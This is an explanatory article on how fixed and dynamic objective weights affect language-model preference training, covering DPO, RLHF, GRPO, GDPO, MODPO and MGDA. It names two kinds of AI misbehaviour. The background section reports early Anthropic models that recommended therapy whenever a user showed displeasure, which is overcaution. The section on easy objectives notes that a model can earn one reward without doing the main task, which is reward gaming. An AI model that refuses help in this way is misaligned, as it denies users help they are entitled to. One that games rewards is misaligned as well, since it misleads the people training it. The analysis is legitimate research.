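# Fixed and dynamic weighting in multi-objective preference training, and how each generalises

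## Background: training one model on several preferences

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on judgements about which of two answers is better. This stage is called preference training, and one model normally has to satisfy several kinds of judgement. The standard example is helpfulness (does the answer do what the user asked?) and harmlessness (does it avoid helping someone do damage?). Each such quality, with its own preference data, loss or reward, is an objective, and its weight determines how much it counts when training updates the model's parameters. Developers can choose the weights before training, which gives fixed weights, or have an algorithm recompute them during training, which gives dynamic weights. The practical question is how much the helpfulness pairs and the harmlessness pairs should each count in an update, and whether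 that choice changes how the model behaves on prompts it has not seen.

Extreme weights plainly change a model's behaviour. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, trained the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on one objective at a time. The starting model scored 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness. Training for helpfulness alone moved these scores to 9.52 and −11.77, and training for harmlessness alone moved them to −7.21 and 13.05. Neither model is desirable, so the interesting cases lie in between, where errors are less obvious. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe early models at the AI company Anthropic that recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness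 and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed it by manually changing the weighting, using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts in training.

### From preference pairs to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, the one an annotator preferred, $y_w$, and the one the annotator rejected, $y_l$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such pairs in two stages. First, a reward model $r(x,y)$ learns to give every response a number. It does this under the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. Then the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy and has parameters $\theta$, generates responses of its own, and reinforcement learning adjusts it towards

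$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before preference training. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. Without the penalty, the policy can drift into text on which the reward model is no longer accurate. With $m$ objectives, the usual extension is to train $m$ reward models and replace $r(x,y)$ with the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)$.

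Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has a known best policy, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels, and the pairs can train the policy directly. The policy in training thus carries an implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$, and the loss for objective $i$ is

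$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_i}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

$\mathcal{D}_i$ is the set of preference pairs for objective $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The policy being trained assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to response $y$ given prompt $x$, and the frozen reference policy assigns it $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The constant $\beta>0$ is the same as before. The loss falls when the implicit reward of the preferred response rises above that of the rejected one.

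Two properties of this loss matter for weighting. First, if training starts from the reference policy, every implicit reward is zero, so every objective's loss begins at $\log 2\approx 0.693$. Second, the gradient from each pair carries a factor $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$, which is 0.5 at the start and shrinks towards zero as the policy learns to order the pair correctly. An objective with easy pairs will therefore tend to account for a smaller share of the update as training proceeds, even if its weight is fixed.

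### The datasets

Three public datasets recur in this research, and they differ in ways that affect how sharply the objectives can conflict.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic built the HH-RLHF dataset from crowdworkers' open-ended conversations with language models. In one task, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. This produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The two kinds come from different conversations, so a model can avoid part of the conflict between the two goals by recognising which kind of request it has received. Bai and colleagues suspect that their preference models (their term for reward models) do something like this.

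*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset built from 44,600 prompts and 166,800 preference annotations. Its dual-preference part has separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels for the same pairs of responses. When one response wins on helpfulness but loses on harmlessness, the two DPO gradients for that pair point in exactly opposite directions, so a small update that lowers one loss on the pair raises the other.

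*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) covers more qualities but leaves out harmlessness. It contains about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, and GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To turn these scores into preference pairs, *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) took all six pairs among the four responses and, for each quality, kept the pairs whose scores differed.

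### Trade-offs and conflicting gradients

The weights form a vector $w=(w_1,\dots,w_m)$ whose entries are non-negative and sum to one, so with two objectives a single number between 0 and 1 determines both weights. In *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) distinguish the preference vector, which records how much a user cares about each objective, from the weights that the algorithm applies at a given step. The two are the same under plain fixed weighting, but a dynamic method can start from equal preferences and apply very unequal weights.

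Comparing the resulting models needs some care, because a model can be better on one objective and worse on another. One model dominates a second if its loss is no higher on any objective and lower on at least one. Suppose model A has a helpfulness loss of 0.50 and a harmlessness loss of 0.40, model B has 0.50 and 0.45, and model C has 0.40 and 0.55. A dominates B, but neither A nor C dominates the other. A model that no achievable model dominates is Pareto optimal, and the outcomes of all such models make up the Pareto front. (A weighted sum of losses cannot reach every part of the front unless the front has the right shape.)

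Nobody can check a large neural network for Pareto optimality, so theorists mostly settle for a local condition. A point is Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)=0\quad\text{for some } w_i\ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^m w_i=1.$$

A point is Pareto stationary if no direction improves every objective to first order. With smooth losses and no constraints, every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary. Neural network losses are not convex, so a Pareto stationary point need not be Pareto optimal, just as a flat spot on a single loss surface need not be its lowest point.

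Gradient conflict is a much weaker condition. Two objectives conflict at $\theta$ if their gradients have a negative inner product, $\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_i,\nabla\mathcal{L}_j\rangle<0$, which means that a small gradient step to lower one loss raises the other. In a toy model with two parameters, a helpfulness gradient of $(2,1)$ and a harmlessness gradient of $(-1,1)$ have an inner product of $-2+1=-1$, so they conflict. To first order, a gradient step of size 0.1 on the weighted sum changes the losses as follows.

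| Weight on helpfulness | Combined gradient | Change in helpfulness loss | Change in harmlessness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (1.4, 1) | −0.38 | +0.04 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 1/3 | (0, 1) | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | (−0.7, 1) | +0.04 | −0.17 |

Any weight between 1/6 and 2/3 improves both objectives despite the conflict. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) chooses 1/3, which makes the combined gradient as short as possible. If the gradients had been $(2,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, a weight of 1/3 would have cancelled them exactly. That point is Pareto stationary, meaning that no choice of weights improves both objectives there.

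A measured conflict between gradients does not by itself show that fixed weights are doing damage. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), whose *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* made the term common, note that averaging conflicting gradients is still the correct way to descend the average loss. They expect trouble when the conflicting gradients also differ greatly in length and curvature is high, because the larger gradient then dominates the step and the step overshoots. Their experiments covered image tasks and simulated control, so applying this diagnosis to language models is an extrapolation. In work on preference training, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, add that a language model's parameter space is so large that gradient directions are very noisy, and a correction based on them can push the update too far towards the objective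 the user cares less about.

### Where the weights enter

Weights can act on the data or the rewards, on the losses, or on the gradients.

Mixing data is the crudest method, and developers can use it without thinking of it as weighting. Bai and colleagues trained preference models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of ten percentage points, each containing 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on held-out comparisons of the other kind. In reinforcement learning, the counterpart is to train the policy on a weighted sum of the rewards.

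Summing losses means minimising $\sum_i w_i\mathcal{L}_i$. Bai and colleagues also tried this, using the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{helpful}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}$ with $\lambda$ between 1 and 10, which corresponds to a normalised harmlessness weight between 0.5 and about 0.91. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest preference model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5% for the largest, with 52 billion. The choice of weights seems to matter less when the model is large enough to learn both objectives, so a large effect in a small model may shrink in a larger one. These results are for preference models, and the policies trained against them may be more sensitive to the weights.

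To combine gradients, the algorithm computes $\nabla\mathcal{L}_i$ separately for each objective and updates the policy with $\sum_i c_i\nabla\mathcal{L}_i$. If the coefficients $c_i$ are constants, this is the same as summing the losses with those weights. The two methods differ when the coefficients depend on the lengths of the gradients or the angles between them, because the algorithm then needs each individual gradient. Storing the full gradients for $m$ objectives and $n$ parameters takes enough memory for $mn$ numbers. Li and colleagues avoided this by using only the gradients of the model's last layer.

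The same weights can produce different trade-offs when applied to DPO losses and to rewards. Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B 99% of the time on helpfulness and 20% of the time on harmlessness, and each objective has weight 0.5. If the policy can fit the pair freely, the weighted sum of DPO losses is lowest when the implicit probability of preferring A is the average of the two, 59.5%. Summing the weighted rewards instead averages the log-odds, about 4.60 and −1.39, which corresponds to an 83% probability of preferring A. The stronger preference has more influence when rewards are summed, so a finding about equal weights in reinforcement learning does not transfer directly to equal weights in DPO.

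### Three meanings of "generalises"

Papers on this subject use the word generalisation for quantities that can move in opposite directions.

In learning theory the word refers to a gap on one and the same measure. The generalisation gap is the value of the measure on the whole data distribution minus its value on the training data. Chen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning*, take as their measure the length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which is zero exactly at Pareto stationary points. They split it up as

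$$\underbrace{R_{\text{pop}}}_{\text{population risk}}=\underbrace{R_{\text{gen}}}_{\text{generalisation gap}}+\underbrace{R_{\text{opt}}}_{\text{training error}}.$$

A model that has learned nothing from its training data has almost no gap but a high population risk, so a small gap alone does not show that a model is good. Comparing how two weighting methods perform on new data therefore requires their training errors as well as their gaps. This measure is also based on the size of gradients, so a low value does not guarantee a low loss, let alone good answers.

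Experimenters in preference training usually use "generalisation" to mean held-out performance. The policy answers prompts that were not in its training set, and a reward model or an AI judge scores the answers on each objective. Vári-Kakas and colleagues, for instance, set aside 15,000 UltraFeedback prompts and had GPT-4o compare each new answer with the best-rated response in the dataset. Held-out performance differs from the generalisation gap in what is scored, as well as in the prompts. The DPO loss, even on held-out pairs, measures how the policy ranks existing responses, whereas the judge scores new responses that the policy writes.

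Held-out scores also depend on which preference model produces them. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the model used in training scored the policy higher than the independent one did. Even the independent score may be too high, since both models can make the same mistakes.

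The most demanding sense of generalisation is transfer to a different distribution of prompts, such as training on one dataset and testing on requests from another source. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model only on UltraFeedback, averaging the four scores. It predicted human choices in OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons with 65.1% accuracy, against 62.6% for the best earlier open model they tested there. This result is about the data and doesn't compare weightings, since the weights were equal throughout. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO policies perform outside their training distribution compared with policies trained on an explicit reward.

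Most of the evidence on fixed and dynamic weights concerns the generalisation gap and held-out performance. The theory bounds the gap and the population risk, largely for supervised learning. The preference-training experiments mostly score answers to new prompts from the same dataset as the training pairs.

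## Fixed weights: what a weighted sum can and cannot reach

Linear scalarisation with fixed weights means minimising

$$F_w(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\mathcal{L}_i(\theta).$$

If every weight is positive, any minimiser $\theta^*$ of this sum is Pareto optimal. Suppose another model $\theta'$ dominated it. No loss would be higher at $\theta'$ and at least one would be lower. Because the weights are positive, this would give $F_w(\theta')<F_w(\theta^*)$, contradicting that $\theta^*$ is a minimiser. The argument fails if a weight is zero, because the sum then leaves out an objective that might be improved without worsening the others. The theorem also concerns global minimisers, and training a neural network isn't guaranteed to find one.

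The converse, that every Pareto optimal model minimises the sum for some choice of weights, is true if the losses are convex. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) restates this standard result. The proof uses the set of all loss vectors that some model achieves, together with every vector that is worse than one of them. Convex losses make this set convex, since a model halfway between two others has losses no higher than the average of theirs. A Pareto optimal point lies on the boundary of the set, so a flat plane touches the set there and leaves all of it on one side. The plane's coefficients are the weights, which can't be negative because the set extends without limit towards higher losses.

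With $\mathcal{L}_1=\theta^2$ and $\mathcal{L}_2=(\theta-1)^2$, for example, the Pareto optimal values of $\theta$ run from 0 to 1. Minimising the weighted sum with weight $w$ on the first loss and $1-w$ on the second gives $\theta=1-w$, so varying $w$ from 0 to 1 reaches every Pareto optimal point. Xin and colleagues conclude more generally that, with convex losses, no algorithm can beat well-chosen fixed weights trained to convergence.

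### A point that no weights select

The converse can fail without convexity. Suppose a developer can choose among only three models, with loss pairs A = (0, 1), B = (1, 0) and C = (0.6, 0.6). None dominates another. Let $w$ be the weight on the first loss.

| Model | Losses | Weighted sum | Largest weighted loss at $w=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | $1-w$ | 0.5 |
| B | (1, 0) | $w$ | 0.5 |
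| C | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.3 |

C wins only if 0.6 is below both $w$ and $1-w$, but the smaller of these is never above 0.5. A developer who wants the balanced model therefore gets A or B at every weight. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with three decision policies, in which linear weighting recovers two but misses the one with the highest value.

The last column of the table is a Tchebycheff score, $\max_i w_i\mathcal{L}_i$. Minimising it selects C for any $w$ between 0.375 and 0.625. In general, the score measures each loss from its best possible value. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses zero as that value for DPO losses but finds the score less suitable for reinforcement learning, where the highest possible reward is hard to determine. The score's gradient comes entirely from whichever weighted loss is currently largest, so training on the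 score, usually in a smoothed form, already amounts to changing the weights as the losses change.

The developer can also do better than C by flipping a fair coin for each request and answering with A or B accordingly. The expected losses are then (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both objectives. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) proves more generally that random mixtures of decision policies fill in the dents in the front. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proposes the same remedy for neural networks. With mixing, weighted sums can reach every point on the new front, although points along a straight edge tie with the edge's ends.

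Choosing between A and B by coin flip improves only the averages. If A helps with anything and B refuses most requests, each user still gets one or the other, and a developer who cares about the worst single answer might reasonably prefer C.

### Whether language models have such a gap

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that fixed weights "provably" fail to capture non-convex fronts and so give suboptimal results. They consider this especially serious for language models trained by reinforcement learning, because sampling responses makes the mapping from parameters to objectives highly non-linear and non-convex.

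The three-point example shows that the first half of the claim is right. But fixed weights don't necessarily give suboptimal models, since any global optimum under positive weights is Pareto optimal. They can miss parts of the Pareto front, depending on the shape of the set of achievable outcomes. We can infer little about this shape from the fact that the mapping from parameters to outcomes is non-convex. For example, if a single prompt has two possible responses and the policy gives the first one probability $\sigma(\theta)$, expected reward is an S-shaped function of $\theta$, neither convex nor concave, yet the achievable pairs of rewards form a straight line.

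The same holds much more generally for rewards. The expected reward on objective $i$ is

$$J_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r_i(x,y)\Big],$$

which is linear in the probabilities $\pi(y\mid x)$. Blending two policies' distributions half and half gives exactly the average of their rewards, so if every distribution is available there are no dents for a weighted sum to miss. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the resulting shape for decision problems with finitely many states and actions. The achievable outcomes form a convex polytope, every weighted sum has an optimum at one of its corners, and the rest of the front consists of mixtures of corners. With rewards alone, a small change in the weights can therefore make the best policy jump from one corner to the next.

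The KL penalty smooths out these jumps. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes the training objective as a weighted sum of expected rewards minus this penalty. The best policy has the same form as for a single reward, with $\sum_i w_i r_i$ in place of $r$, so it changes continuously with the weights.

DPO needs a separate argument, because its loss is not linear in the probabilities. Consider a tabular policy, which has its own adjustable score, or logit, $z_{x,y}$ for every response to every prompt and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. In the ratio of two responses' probabilities the normalising constant cancels, so the loss on one pair is

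$$\log\big(1+\exp(-\beta(z_{x,y_w}-z_{x,y_l})+c)\big),$$

where $c$ depends only on the reference policy. This is a convex function of the logits, and so is any positively weighted sum of such terms. The converse theorem applies, and fixed weights reach the whole front of training losses.

For example, suppose the helpfulness annotator prefers response 1 and the harmlessness annotator prefers response 2, and let $s$ be the implicit reward of response 1 minus that of response 2. The helpfulness and harmlessness losses are $\log(1+e^{-s})$ and $\log(1+e^{s})$. With weight $w$ on helpfulness, their weighted sum is lowest where $\sigma(s)=w$, so a weight of 0.8 gives losses of about 0.22 and 1.61, and a weight of 0.5 gives 0.69 for both. Moving $w$ from 0 to 1 passes through every possible compromise, even though the labels are opposite.

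Zhong and colleagues prove a similar theorem for supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO. They assume that the policy can represent every distribution over responses and that training reaches the maximum for every set of weights. They describe both assumptions as easy to satisfy, which seems optimistic for a method that trains only a small add-on to a frozen model, although the fronts in their experiments were convex. Their proof for DPO draws one of two models at random and averages their losses, but that average is not the loss of a single policy that blends the two models' probabilities. The convexity argument avoids this problem.

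Any real gap must therefore come from limits on the policies a network can express. Networks of a given size may be able to produce two good extreme policies but not their blend. Hu and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens in a much simpler supervised problem, where a two-layer linear network with a shared hidden layer of width $q$ is trained on $k$ regression tasks with the same inputs and squared error. If $q\ge k$, the network fits every task as well as any linear model can, so there is no trade-off. If $q<k$, improving the fit on one task can worsen it on another. In the two cases they analysed, $q=1$ and $q=k-1$, the achievable outcomes form a union of $2^{k-1}$ curved surfaces, and a weighted sum cannot reach Pareto optimal points in the valleys where surfaces meet at an angle.

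For $q=1$, Hu and colleagues show that weighted sums cover the whole front if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. Under mild assumptions about the front's shape, this condition is also necessary. It always holds for two tasks, since flipping one sign is enough. For three, it holds only if the product of the three pairwise correlations is not negative. If the best predictions for $k$ tasks point in random directions, the probability that the condition holds falls as $2^{-O(k^2)}$. Hu and colleagues also trained 100,000 models with random task weights on three robot-arm prediction tasks that violate the condition. The solutions clustered near the corners and edges of the front, doing well on one or two tasks, while two versions of MGDA found balanced solutions in the middle.

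How far this carries over to preference training depends on where the conflict comes from. In Hu and colleagues' problem, the tasks conflict because the network is too narrow, and widening it removes the conflict. When annotators give opposite labels to the same pair, more capacity doesn't remove the conflict, but the tabular argument shows that fixed weights can handle it. When a large language model is trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, the conflict probably comes more from opposing labels than from limited capacity. Limited capacity is a more likely source with small models, low-rank adapters or many objectives. Lu and colleagues don't separate the two sources. They compared their dynamic methods with three fixed weightings of accuracy, conciseness and clarity, too few to show that fixed weights couldn't reach some part of the front.

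### Scales and easy objectives

In practice, fixed weights more often fail for more ordinary reasons. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) lists sensitivity to scale, differently calibrated rewards and interference between gradients. Scale is the simplest of these problems. If one reward typically varies by 4 points between answers and another by 0.5, equal weights give the first eight times the influence. Xin and colleagues encountered this problem with CityScapes, a street-scene dataset on which the loss for labelling objects is about ten times the loss for estimating depth. Most of the best trade-offs on test data came from models that gave labelling a weight below 0.2. DPO losses are less affected by scale at the start of training, because they all start at $\log 2$.

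Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with positive advantages become more likely. With several objectives, practitioners usually add up the rewards before normalising. *Decomposer* (2026) explains that the reward with the highest variance can then dominate the total even if the others have substantial weights.

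Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point to a second loss of information. Take two pass-or-fail rewards and two sampled answers, the first of which fails both tests. If the second answer passes one test, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If it passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, and the advantages are exactly the same. Their fix, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward separately before applying the weights:

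$$A=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}.$$

The answer that passes both tests now gets an advantage of 1.41 instead of 0.71. A final normalisation over the whole batch keeps the overall size of the advantages stable as the number of rewards grows.

GDPO's gains over GRPO are moderate. Over five runs of training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, GDPO raised average accuracy on a separate benchmark from 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does, produced no correctly formatted answers in this experiment. On mathematics, with rewards for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens, GDPO beat GRPO on all five benchmarks for the smallest model tested. For a larger model, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of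 the five, but it broke the length limit more often.

GDPO also falls between fixed and dynamic weighting. The developer's $w_k$ never change, but each raw reward is multiplied by $w_k/\operatorname{std}(r_k)$, which differs from prompt to prompt. If 15 of 16 answers respect the length limit, the one that breaks it gets a length advantage of −3.75 before weighting, so an objective the model has almost mastered can still produce large updates.

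Fixed weights correct for differences in difficulty between objectives less easily than for differences in scale. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the models learned to keep answers short within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped during that time. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Lowering it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on the AIME competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. Lu and colleagues similarly object that, under fixed weights, an objective that has stopped improving keeps its full share of the weight for the rest of training.

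Liu and colleagues got better results without changing the weights, by giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct. Under GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original model's 85.6%. With this new reward, lowering the weight on length had a steady, predictable effect. So before blaming fixed weights for a poor trade-off, it helps to check whether the model can earn one of the rewards without doing the main task.

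Published training pipelines still mostly use weighted sums. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* calls adding up the rewards the "dominant practical workaround", and Liu and colleagues describe summing and then applying GRPO as the general practice. Several research systems from 2026 have moved to GDPO. *Decomposer* uses it to train a model that turns symbolic music into programs, *APE* (2026) uses it to improve prompts for image generation, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent, with a weighted sum of the normalised advantages. Most of this work is only loosely related to helpfulness and harmlessness, and none of it is evidence of what the developers of large commercial assistants do.

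### Weighted rewards in a DPO loss

In the earlier example, equal weights gave a 59.5% preference for response A when applied to DPO losses and 83% when applied to rewards. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which produces the weighted-reward result without reinforcement learning.

The derivation starts from the policy that is best for the combined reward $\sum_i w_i r_i$. Its implicit reward $\hat r$ equals that combined reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The labels in dataset $\mathcal{D}_k$, however, reflect objective $k$ alone. To predict them, MODPO subtracts the other objectives' contributions and divides by $w_k$. Writing $\Delta$ for the value of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, the loss is

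$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{w_k}\big(\Delta\hat r-\sum_{j\ne k}w_j\,\Delta r_j\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The sum over $j$ is the margin term, which the developer computes with reward models trained beforehand on the other objectives. In the example, with log-odds of 4.60 and −1.39 and weights of 0.5, the loss on the helpfulness pairs is lowest at $\Delta\hat r=0.5\times4.60-0.5\times1.39\approx1.60$. This corresponds to a probability of 83%, the same as weighted rewards give. If the more helpful response were much more harmful, $\Delta\hat r$ would be negative, and the policy would learn to rank that response below the one the helpfulness annotators rejected.

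Zhou and colleagues tested this with six weightings on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset that labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. With two existing reward models used in place of the annotators, MODPO's front was at least as good as that of reinforcement learning on weighted rewards, and better than that of a weighted sum of DPO losses. Training one model took about 4 GPU hours, compared with nearly 14 for reinforcement learning. The method depends on the quality and scale of the reward models in the margin, and every new weighting needs another training run.

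### One policy for many weights

Developers seldom know the right weights in advance, so they need many such runs. Xin and colleagues trained 54 models to draw one front for two tasks, using six learning rates for each of nine mixing ratios. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible combinations of weights for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* proposes training a small portfolio of policies that together serve many weightings.

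Other researchers train a single policy that takes the weights as an input. Each training step draws new weights at random and uses the same weights to score the policy's answers. The weights vary from step to step but don't depend on training progress, and each user can set them once and keep them. *Panacea* places them inside a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on top of a frozen model. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, write them into the prompt, for example as a number after the word "Helpfulness". The policy then produces two answers, reward models score them on each objective, and the answer with the higher weighted score becomes the preferred one in an ordinary DPO update. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the resulting model balanced the two objectives better than the alternatives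 they tried, including averaging the parameters of models trained separately on each objective, though the separate models trained with DPO scored higher on their own objectives.

A single policy can also learn to ignore the weights it is given and behave much the same for everyone. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, but they used simulated control tasks, so whether the results apply to language models is a guess. They found that adding up the objectives' advantages early let opposing signals cancel, which removed 60 to 65% of their combined size per update. Their method limits each objective's update separately before applying the weights. It also adds a term that pushes the policy to make its behaviour differ more when two sets of weights are further apart.

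Conditioning a model on the weights reduces the number of training runs needed, but it does not change which points a weighted sum can select. *HyperDPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues) adds a penalty on the angle between the loss vector and the weight vector, so that training can settle at points on a non-convex Pareto front that the plain sum would miss.

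## Conflict-avoiding gradient methods

With fixed weights, an update can lower the weighted sum of the losses while raising one of them. Conflict-avoiding methods try to find an update that improves all objectives at once by recomputing the weights at every step from the objectives' gradients. Most of them build on the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012. Sener and Koltun adapted MGDA to deep networks for image recognition in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018), and later researchers applied the idea to preference training.

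### From the worst improvement to the shortest vector

Write $g_i=\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$ for the gradient of objective $i$, and let the update be $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta d$ with a small step size $\eta$. To first order, loss $i$ falls by $\eta\langle g_i,d\rangle$. The conflict-avoiding direction makes the smallest of these improvements as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|d\|\le 1}\;\min_{i}\;\langle g_i,d\rangle.$$

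Without the limit on the length of $d$, doubling $d$ would double every improvement and the problem would have no solution.

Solving this directly is impractical, because $d$ has one entry for every parameter of the model. But the smallest of $m$ numbers is also their smallest possible weighted average, since the average is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest number. So $\min_i\langle g_i,d\rangle=\min_w\langle g_w,d\rangle$, where $g_w=\sum_i w_ig_i$ and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The expression $\langle g_w,d\rangle$ is linear in $d$ and in $w$, and both range over closed, bounded, convex sets, so the minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to change places:

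$$\max_{\|d\|\le1}\min_w\langle g_w,d\rangle=\min_w\max_{\|d\|\le1}\langle g_w,d\rangle=\min_w\|g_w\|.$$

The last step holds because, for given weights, the best direction of length 1 points along $g_w$. This dual problem has only $m$ unknowns. The vectors $g_w$ form the convex hull of the gradients, and MGDA uses the shortest of them, $d^*$, as its update.

Moving from $d^*$ a little way towards any gradient $g_i$ stays inside the hull, so it cannot give a shorter vector. This means that $\langle d^*,g_i-d^*\rangle\ge0$, or

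$$\langle g_i,d^*\rangle\ge\|d^*\|^2\quad\text{for every } i.$$

To first order, every objective therefore improves by at least $\eta\|d^*\|^2$, and an objective with positive weight improves by exactly that amount. If $d^*$ is zero, the model is at a Pareto stationary point and MGDA stops.

The update depends only on the convex hull of the objectives' gradients, so adding a second copy of an objective does not change it. Under equal weights, a copy would double that objective's influence. This matters when objectives overlap, as honesty and truthfulness do in UltraFeedback.

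### Two gradients worked through

For two objectives, the squared length of $wg_1+(1-w)g_2$ is a quadratic in $w$, so the solution has a closed form:

$$w=\min\!\Big(1,\max\!\Big(0,\frac{\langle g_2-g_1,\,g_2\rangle}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2}\Big)\Big).$$

If $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-2,3)$, their inner product is $-2$. Equal weights give the vector $(-0.5,1.5)$, and a descent step of size 0.1 along it lowers the second loss by 0.55 but raises the first by 0.05. The formula gives $w=15/18=5/6$, so MGDA's vector is $\tfrac56(1,0)+\tfrac16(-2,3)=(0.5,0.5)$, and the same size step along it lowers both losses by 0.05.

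Protecting the first objective reduces the total fall in the two losses from 0.50 to 0.10. Any weight on the first objective between 2/3 and 13/15 would improve both objectives, not only MGDA's. A weight of 0.75, for example, would lower the first loss by 0.025 and the second by 0.175.

MGDA can depart from equal weights even when the gradients don't conflict. If $g_2$ were $(3,1)$, the fraction in the formula would be 1.4, which the formula clips to 1. MGDA would follow $g_1$ alone, and the second objective would still improve three times as fast as the first.

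### Why a nearly solved objective stalls training

In the example, $g_1$ has length 1 and $g_2$ has length 3.6, yet $g_1$ receives five sixths of the weight. Short gradients get more weight because the algorithm minimises the length of the weighted combination. When two gradients are at right angles, their weights are inversely proportional to the squares of their lengths, so a gradient one tenth as long as the other gets a hundred times the weight.

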